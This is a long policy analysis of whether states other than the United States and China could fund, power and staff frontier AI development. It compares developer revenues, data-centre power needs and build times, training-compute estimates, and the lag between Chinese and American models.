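Together, the five could afford it. But Leicht doubts that Japan or Britain would join, and without them the cost would rise to 1.2 per cent of the other three states' combined GDP. If the rest of the EU and Australia also paid, it would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

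The fiscal obstacle seems smaller than Leicht or Abecassis and colleagues suggest, at least for the first four years. Leicht says that no government could fund the project alone, and Abecassis and colleagues think a single middle power would need something like a wartime economy to sustain a frontier programme. Germany would have to find 2.5 per cent of GDP a year, far less than countries spend in a major war, and Leicht compares the total to special debt packages that Germany has taken on before. But Germany would still be spending more on one AI company than it spent on its armed forces in 2024, with no assurance that the company would succeed, and Leicht doubts that any treasury would happily agree to that.

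The United Arab Emirates would need to spend more than a fifth of its GDP each year on a frontier programme, so it would have to draw on its sovereign wealth funds. Those funds are a less secure source than they were. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Why revenue matters more than the size of the treasury

Customers cover most of the leading American developers' costs, so these companies don't depend on government money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, Rijo reports, despite spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. A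 government programme without customers would have to cover all of this spending itself.

Expected revenue also attracts investors and lenders, so a developer can build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But the large American cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Five large American technology companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of that year, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to Rhodium. If lenders lost confidence in future revenue, even the leading developers would have to slow down.

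Chinese developers earn much less. The revenue figures below are from Epoch AI's comparison, as reported in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, and the valuations are from Rhodium.

| Developer | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Company value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 |
| ByteDance | 4 | – |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | – |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 46 |
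| Moonshot AI | 1 | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 163 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | – |

The six Chinese companies together earn about $11 billion, roughly a tenth of the two American companies' total. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI business. Anthropic also counts the full price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its share. DeepSeek's revenue is particularly uncertain. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's figure as $500 million, half of Epoch AI's. Using Epoch AI's figure would halve DeepSeek's multiple.

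Chinese companies have many users but charge them little. DeepSeek and several others also release open-weight models, which competitors can sell access to. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on using its models. After Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, the company's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88 to 22 per cent within 20 days.

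Yet low revenue hasn't stopped Chinese developers from building strong models. ByteDance and Alibaba can fund AI from their advertising, shopping and cloud businesses. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from investors in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as much as in all of 2025. Those investors are paying for future growth, which is why the multiples in the table are so high. China as a whole is investing about $13 in AI infrastructure for each dollar these six companies earn a year, compared with less than $8 in the United States for each dollar OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Patient investors and rich parent companies can therefore substitute for revenue for some time, but this funding is already under strain. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of 2026, after a surplus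 of 170 billion yuan a year earlier.

Most middle powers have neither large AI revenues nor companies rich enough to fund a frontier programme without them. You and Bye put the revenue of Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, at less than $1 billion a year. A new coalition company would start with no customers. Leicht expects governments to be its first customers and thinks they might have to push their own industries to buy its models even where American ones were available. Even if the company won every customer that OpenAI and Anthropic had in August 2026, the resulting $105 billion a year would fall short of Leicht's $125 billion, before subtracting the cost of serving those customers.

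## Electricity and data-centre sites

A coalition would need 5 to 6 gigawatts (GW) of electricity to run the three million chips in Leicht's plan. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Many countries generate ten times what the plan would need, but far fewer can bring several hundred megawatts to a single site within two years. For frontier AI, that ability matters more than national generation.

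### How much power a cluster draws

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites figures from SpaceX's share filing for two of the site's early clusters, each with 110,000 Nvidia chips. The cluster of GB200s draws about 210 MW and the cluster of newer GB300s draws 220 MW, or about 2 kW per chip.

These figures cover only the servers. For all the computing hardware at a site, known as IT power, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives 129 MW for 58,300 B300s at a Meta data centre, or 2.2 kilowatts each. It gives 210 MW for 125,600 of Google's TPUv7s at a site that Anthropic uses, or 1.7 kilowatts each. Cooling and other equipment add to this:

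site power = number of chips × IT power per chip × overhead

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that a data centre's total power is 1.2 times its IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. At these ratios, the 170 to 220 MW of IT power needed for 100,000 of the newest chips, such as the B300, becomes 200 to 310 MW in total. The same number of H100s needs only 130 to 180 MW, but a B300 has 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

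Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in late 2026, has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, that much power could run about 566,000 chips, close to the roughly 550,000 that Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports at the site. With an overhead factor of 1.4, the whole site needs about 1.7 GW. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 per cent of the time, so the second-largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, might be larger than Colossus 2.

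Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 480 at Huawei's Horinger data centre. China would need about 3.1 GW of IT power to match Colossus 2's computing capacity with the chips used at Horinger.

A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 61,000 H100-equivalents for nine months. At Colossus 2's efficiency, they would draw only 52 MW, which is as much as many factories use. Matching the 615,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 would take about 520 MW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) finds that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could avoid needing that much power at one site by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable,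 which would also help a state that had several medium-sized sites but no very large one.

### Why total generation is a poor guide

If Colossus 2 runs at an average of 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, which Epoch AI finds is typical, it uses 9 to 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Britain generates a little under 300 terawatt-hours, so a similar site there would use 3 or 4 per cent of national output. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, enough in principle for seven such sites. In one scenario reported in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, data centres of all kinds would use only 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030.

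A small grid can still rule a country out. Iceland has cheap, clean power and a cold climate, but it generates only about 20 terawatt-hours a year, most of which already goes to aluminium smelters. The Colossus 2 data centre would use roughly half of Iceland's total generation.

In larger countries, the difficulty is getting electricity to the site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of data-centre economics, reports that connecting a new power source to the American grid took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. It also reports that North American buyers wait more than two years for a large transformer, which converts electricity between high and low voltages.

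Grid operators plan for the few hours of highest demand, so most grids have spare capacity the rest of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could take on 110 GW of new data centres if those centres cut their demand 1 per cent of the time. A training run could in principle pause during these cuts and restart from a checkpoint, although the owner's chips would sit idle in the meantime.

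Many American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, and Cleanview found that the site had no utility power. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power less than eight months later and 946 MW by June 2026. New Carlisle took 32 months to go from bare land to 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will also burn gas on site to avoid the queue.

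This speed depends on gas supplies, available turbines and officials willing to approve them quickly. The turbines can also harm people living nearby. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in parts of Memphis after SpaceXAI installed turbines at the older Colossus 1.

A government can also limit the size of a site directly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA, Four Partners Plan 200,000+ GPUs in Israel by 2030* (2026) reports a proposal to cap sites in Israel at 200 MW. The 200,000 or more planned chips would need at least 440 MW of IT power at 2.2 kW each, so under the cap developers would have to spread them over three or more sites.

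### How long each country takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. For each country they estimated construction costs, taxes, electricity prices, revenue and the time from project approval to first operation. They averaged the results for a data centre that waits for a grid connection and one that uses gas turbines in the meantime. The table shows six of the ten countries.

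| Country | Months from approval to first operation | What helps | What slows projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | Fast delivery of major projects | War risk, shipping, insurance |
| United States | 24 | On-site gas, quick permits in states such as Texas | Grid queues, transformers, local opposition |
| Finland | 24–36 | Wind power, permits processed in parallel | Transmission bottlenecks |
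| France | 24–36 | Sites with land permits already in place | Late start on gigawatt-scale projects |
| United Kingdom | 34 | Shorter grid waits in Scotland | Grid waits of five years or more elsewhere |
| Germany | 42 | – | One of Europe's most congested grids |

In the model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre $543 million, about 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, but an extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth. The baseline leaves out the war with Iran, whose forces have threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. In a scenario with a prolonged war, the Emirates falls to sixth.

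The timelines make countries where permits are the main obstacle look faster than they are, because they start only after a project has its major permits and a plan for power. They also end at first operation, and a 100 MW data centre then takes about another year to reach full capacity. The paper describes 100 MW as too small for frontier training.

For a state trying to keep up, the delay matters more than the lost revenue. The same project takes 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would grow 3.5-fold in 18 months. Growth may be slowing, however. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, only 1.8 times Colossus 2's current capacity, though a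 faster builder could still overtake Fairwater.

The five largest sites on that list are all American, each with between 1.5 and 2.3 GW of IT power due in 2027 or 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what the leaders built years earlier. The EU had not begun building any of its gigafactories by June 2026, more than a year after announcing them. The sites that Epoch AI tracks start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

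Construction is better evidence of a state's data-centre capacity than announcements are. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects only a quarter of the power planned for the giant projects it identified to come into active use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that developers drop two-thirds of data-centre power requests when the grid operator asks them to pay.

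The Carnegie model omits China, Japan and Saudi Arabia. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster, so it can run chips that use more power. Yet China's Horinger site was slower to build than Colossus 2 or New Carlisle. According to Epoch AI, it had 42 MW of IT power 20 months after land clearing began and 170 MW after 34 months. About a quarter of the server racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly empty, which suggests a shortage of chips or customers rather than electricity.

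Japan looks more constrained. It imports most of its fuel, and its eastern and western grids run at different frequencies, with limited capacity to pass power between them. *Tokens, Watts, and Geography* groups it with India and South Korea as countries that have committed large sums to domestic computing before their grids can support it. In the Carnegie model, a project in South Korea takes 40 months. Japan may be similar, but that is a guess.

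*Tokens, Watts, and Geography* also places the part of the United States served by PJM in the same "power constrained" group as Germany and Britain. PJM, a grid operator covering much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, failed to secure enough capacity for 2027–28 to meet its reliability target. Developers there can build in Texas instead, but British developers have fewer alternatives.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, HUMAIN, in May 2025 with plans that included 500 MW of computing with AMD. Energy Connects' *Market outlook* calls cheap, reliable power the most durable advantage in AI infrastructure and describes the Gulf as the region exploiting it fastest. The evidence on costs makes that doubtful, at least with respect to price.

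### Why cheap electricity is not enough

With an overhead of 1.3, a B300 draws about 2.9 kilowatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a US electricity price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which the chip's power costs about 21 cents an hour. They also assume a GB200, a slightly older chip, rents for $10 an hour. Even at four times the US price, electricity would cost less than a tenth of that rent. Britain's high electricity prices are therefore a much smaller handicap than its long waits for grid connections.

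*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines whether energy-rich developing countries could export computing. The model covers 85 countries with limited capacity. It calculates each country's cost of computing from hardware, electricity and data-centre construction, after correcting for energy subsidies. It then adds a cost for network delays between the data centre and the buyer, and a "sovereignty premium" that makes computing more expensive when the buyer distrusts the host country. A country can export only if it is still competitive after these additions.

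Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of production costs and sells at similar prices everywhere, so these costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has just 5 MW of data-centre capacity and attracts almost no foreign investment to build more. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only middling.

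High financing costs can outweigh the savings from cheap power. If a local operator's cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than a large American cloud company's, each chip-hour costs about 29 cents more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, removes nearly all the remaining export potential. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts and political alignment with buyers.

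Part of this conclusion applies only to exporters. A government training a model for its own use doesn't need to attract foreign customers, but it still needs affordable finance and, in most cases, chips that the US government will let it have.

Lokshin agrees with the Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that power prices matter little, but the two emphasise different obstacles, partly because they compare different countries. Most of the ten countries in the Carnegie study are rich democracies that large cloud companies already trust, so they differ more in how quickly they can connect a data centre. Lokshin's 85 countries include many that would struggle to attract a data centre even if they could connect it immediately.

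### Hosting a data centre without developing a model

Malaysia has large data centres in Johor, but no Malaysian company trains frontier models. A foreign company can bring the chips, engineers and customers, while the host country supplies only land, power and permits. Building more sites of this kind would increase the share of the world's chips located in Malaysia without creating a Malaysian frontier developer.

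Some classifications count the chips in a country regardless of who owns them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud services that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" that can do neither. A country can belong to the Compute North because an American cloud company has installed the right chips there.

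A state that hosts a data centre can regulate it, tax it and, in an emergency, try to take it over. The state could also reserve some capacity to run models for its own hospitals or armed forces. But Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that even a country able to run all its AI at home must keep importing new chips and new models, so it gains only a little independence.

The most lasting benefit may be the power connection. Owners replace chips every three to six years, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the building, power and cooling equipment last 15 years. A state with a working 500 MW site could install a new cluster there much sooner than a state that first had to apply for a grid connection. If the state also had chips, money and an experienced team, the site could help it develop a frontier model two or more years sooner.

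Power works better as a pass-or-fail test with a deadline than as a score that rises with every gigawatt when ranking states. A reasonable test for late 2026 is whether a state could supply about 500 MW to one site, or to a few linked ones, within two years. The United States and China pass, and so does the United Arab Emirates if the security situation allows. France and Finland might pass with a site that already has permits and a strong grid connection. Britain and Germany would probably miss the deadline unless they allowed large-scale on-site generation, but they could pass with another year or two. Iceland would struggle to meet any deadline without building much more generation or diverting power from its smelters.

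## Domestic laboratories and the models they have trained

A state can have enough chips, researchers, money and electricity and still lack a company that can turn them into a frontier model. A finished model is the most direct evidence that such a company exists, because outsiders can test it and training it required all of these inputs together. But a model can overstate domestic capability if its developer started from a foreign model, trained it on a foreign model's answers or tuned it to the tests. Outsiders can also underestimate a state's capability, because some of the strongest models are never released to the public.

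### How a published model can mislead

Many national models are foreign models with some extra training. Of the roughly 63 government-backed model projects that CNAS tracks, 21 train a model from scratch. Another 25 name the model they started from, and 14 of those name Meta's Llama. The remaining 17 or so don't disclose enough to tell. Adapting an existing model to a local language may be what a government needs, but it takes a small fraction of the computing required to train one from scratch and skips the hardest part of the work.

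A model's name doesn't always indicate its origin. K2 Think, launched in 2025 by a state university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42, is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver's model contained a component from Qwen. American companies adapt foreign models too. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

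Distillation is harder to spot because the developer does train its own model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

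Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its general ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, therefore keeps some tests private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model released in June 2026 with two American ones. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
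|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 42 | 61 | 78 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Tuning may explain part of this discrepancy. But the mathematics and science tests are now too easy to distinguish much between strong models, and GLM-5.2 was already behind on the public software test. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. Its results on the private tests were also worse than the developer's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

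Unreleased models distort the comparison in the opposite direction, by hiding part of the leaders' strength. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, but RANE (2026) points out that such rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which was not on public sale. CAISI had access to an early version of Mythos, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5. Public rankings alone would therefore have understated the American lead in that area.

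### Counting models by country

Stanford HAI counts models that were state of the art, historically important or highly cited. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. This count depends heavily on how often companies release models. OpenAI released 19 of the models, and LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five.

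A count based on training compute is less subjective. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's data and includes every known model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It credits a model to each country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so one model can count several times. Secret models may be missing.

The main weakness of this count is that 10^23 FLOP is now a very low threshold. Training such a model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many universities could afford. A hundred H100s could train one in about five weeks at 35 per cent utilisation. Raising the threshold removes most countries from the count, and raising it further removes most Chinese models. The table sorts some well-known models by the highest threshold they pass, using compute estimates from Epoch AI.

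| Threshold (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-235B |
| 10^25 | 5 weeks | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max |
| 10^26 | 11 months | Grok 3, Grok 4 | – |

The training compute estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative because their developers disclosed little. Outside the United States and China, the French developer Mistral probably passed 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large 2 in 2024, but few others have come close.

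But compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1 but scored slightly lower (138.7 against 139.3). GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. A high compute threshold would identify developers that have managed very large training runs but exclude some of the best models of 2025.

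At the lower thresholds, many more states could join the list. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at about 3×10^24 FLOP, for $8 million to $14 million using H100s. This estimate is too low because it assumes that each chip does more than three times as much useful work as DeepSeek's did. The corrected cost is roughly $28 million to $47 million, still within the $52 million that Malagon and colleagues consider affordable. Neither estimate includes the cost of experiments or most of the staff.

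### A worked example: South Korea's A.X K1

A.X K1 shows how an outsider can estimate a model's training compute and check the result. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, led the consortium that trained it from scratch under the South Korean programme from which Naver was dropped. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two to predict the next token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

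A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its parts. About 33 billion parameters are active for any one token. CNAS gives the training data as about 10 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2×10^24 FLOP

Counting all 519 billion of A.X K1's parameters would give an estimate of 3.1×10^25 FLOP, about 16 times too high, and would put the model in the same class as GPT-4.

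The formula assumes that the model was trained on each token once. It leaves out some smaller operations and the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Its results still agree well with better data where those exist. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, it gives 3.3×10^24 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4×10^24.

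The number of chips provides a second check on the figure of 2×10^24 operations. SK Telecom used 1,024 Nvidia H200s at first and 1,536 later, over about 73 days, which comes to between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours. An H200 can do at most 9.89×10^14 operations a second at the standard 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips could have done between 6.4×10^24 and 9.6×10^24 operations. Doing 2×10^24 would have required a utilisation of 21 to 31 per cent. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for such runs, and the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives about 33 per cent. SK Telecom trained at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's peak speed, so utilisation measured against that peak would be half as high.

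The two methods agree, so the reported figures are at least consistent with each other. An implied utilisation of 90 per cent would have suggested that the consortium had exaggerated its token count or started from somebody else's model, while 2 per cent would have suggested a badly run project or undisclosed training.

Grok 4, still the largest training run with a public estimate, used 250 times as much compute as A.X K1. SK Telecom's cluster would need 50 years to match it at the pace of A.X K1's training. Even GPT-5 used about 33 times as much compute as A.X K1. Both models are from 2025, and if frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of late 2026 would be about 2,500 times the size of A.X K1's.

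A.X K1 is nevertheless good evidence that a South Korean team can train a large model from scratch. It does not show whether the team could manage a run on 100,000 chips, where hardware would fail about 65 times as often as in SK Telecom's cluster. South Korea also still depends on American hardware for such projects. The consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean AI chip designer, but it trained the model on Nvidia chips.

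### The Chinese laboratories

China is the only country besides the United States with several strong developers. Between April and July 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a model that was the best in China at the time on some measure. Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 Max on 3 August, according to TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026). China would therefore keep its position if one company failed, while France or Canada might lose theirs.

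After Kimi K3 was released on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a website that ranks models. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI wrote that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

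A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a less favourable assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In it, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent but far behind the best American models. On a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

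That assessment covers only hacking, so it can't refute a claim about coding or general ability. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than other models' scores because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks. And the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the results suggest. Still, Kimi K3 was not close to the American models at hacking, which is one of the abilities governments care about most.

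The Chinese capability lag is the time between a level of performance appearing at the frontier and a Chinese developer reaching it. Estimates of this lag vary a good deal. The table includes figures for open-weight models because the best ones in 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese models, all-round | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
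| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all-round | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all-round | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight models, all-round | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Best Chinese models | 3–6 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts define a lag. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so two models seldom score exactly the same. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three options: date the lag from the release of the next better frontier model, date it from the release of the next worse one, or fit smooth trends to both countries' models. Kimi K3 ranked just below Fable 5, which had come out in June, so the first option gives a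 lag of little more than a month. The second gives a longer lag because it starts from an older model that ranked below Kimi K3. scaling01 prefers smooth trends, which seems right for comparing countries because the result depends less on who released a model last.

The same problem affects the four-month figure for open-weight models. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes seven months. The four-month figure would match the 8-point gap only if the frontier had risen much faster in 2026.

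A gap in scores can also sound smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent. On the Epoch index, a gap of 8 points out of roughly 150 is only about 5 per cent but represents several months of progress.

It is reasonable to say that Chinese models trailed American ones by about half a year for most of 2026, with a shorter lag on popular public tests and a longer one on some private ones. The newest estimate comes from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, reported by *The Information* and summarised in Michael Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months and expected it to reach nine if they could no longer distil American models. They know Chinese models better than any outsider, but their estimate is informal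 and has no published method.

If losing distillation would add three to six months to the lag, as they forecast, the US official may be right that distillation explains much of the recent narrowing of the gap. But a company that expected to be only nine months behind without it must have considerable skill of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text.

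Moonshot is particularly exposed. A US official has accused it of distilling one of Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 is much better at some tasks than at others. According to Parekh's summary, Moonshot also got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, which were vital to training Kimi K3. After the November rule on remote access, the company abandoned a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Kimi K3 is good evidence of what Moonshot could do in July 2026, but the company may struggle to train a successor on chips located in China.

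### Developers in other countries

No developer outside the United States and China has a comparable record. CNAS, citing a July 2026 public leaderboard, finds that companies in those two countries built nearly all the top-ranked models.

Mistral probably comes closest. Its models are the most common base for national AI projects after Llama, ahead of Google's and Alibaba's. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on the Epoch index, about as high as American models from the previous autumn. It was 12 points behind OpenAI's o3, or about ten months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The score is very uncertain, and the lower end of its range would put the model no higher than the original GPT-4.

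Mistral's next large model, Mistral Large 3, came out in December 2025 after training on 3,000 H200s. The company did not publish the number of training tokens. If the run lasted three months and used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, it would have taken about 8×10^24 FLOP, four times A.X K1's total but less than a sixtieth of Grok 4's. Mistral has the experience to train a good model from scratch, but not near the leaders' scale. Like SK Telecom, it relies on Nvidia's chips.

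The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, but it had already trained large models of its own. Its Falcon 180B, trained in 2023, took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP by the formula above, nearly twice as much as A.X K1. The Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Think has since trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. These projects show engineering skill, but their training compute has grown far more slowly than that of frontier models.

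Canada's Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and it designed its 2025 model Command A, with 111 billion parameters, to run on two chips. This suits the many customers who want a model they can run cheaply on their own premises. Because Cohere hasn't tried to build the largest model it can, its models are weak evidence of what Canada could build with more money.

### Google DeepMind and the United Kingdom

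Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is the hardest developer to assign to a country. Its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but its owner is American and most of the chips it uses are outside Britain.

Databases differ on whether they credit Google DeepMind's models to the United States or the United Kingdom. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, yet its data list Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than GPT-5.2 in late 2025, under both countries. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work as Google's when it ranks organisations, and credits the United Kingdom with one notable model in 2025. If the United Kingdom were also credited with all 12 of Google's notable models that year, it would move from joint fourth place to third, well ahead of South Korea.

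Britain's Parliament can regulate what DeepMind does in London and could even order it to stop some of its work there. A treaty to limit frontier AI development would therefore need Britain's cooperation, or at least an assurance that DeepMind's London staff would follow the same rules as their American colleagues.

Britain has much less power to keep Gemini available, because Google controls the chips and the trained parameters, and the US government can give orders to Google. An order like the June 2026 directive to Anthropic could lock British researchers in London out of a model they had helped build. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, divide the world into producer and dependent states and name only the United States and China as producers, which leaves Britain among the dependent states.

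If Google left, Britain would keep some of the company's staff but not its computing. It would have more people with frontier experience than almost any other country without a frontier developer of its own. Some of Google's staff might join a new British laboratory, but others would probably move abroad to keep their salaries and access to Google's chips. The new laboratory would still need hundreds of thousands of chips and a large grid connection.

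Whether Britain counts as a frontier state depends on the purpose of the classification. For measuring independent capability, it makes most sense to count DeepMind as American and Britain as a second-tier state with unusually good researchers. A table of where research takes place can reasonably count Gemini for both Britain and the United States, provided that nobody adds up the national totals. A list of governments able to regulate a frontier developer should include Britain.

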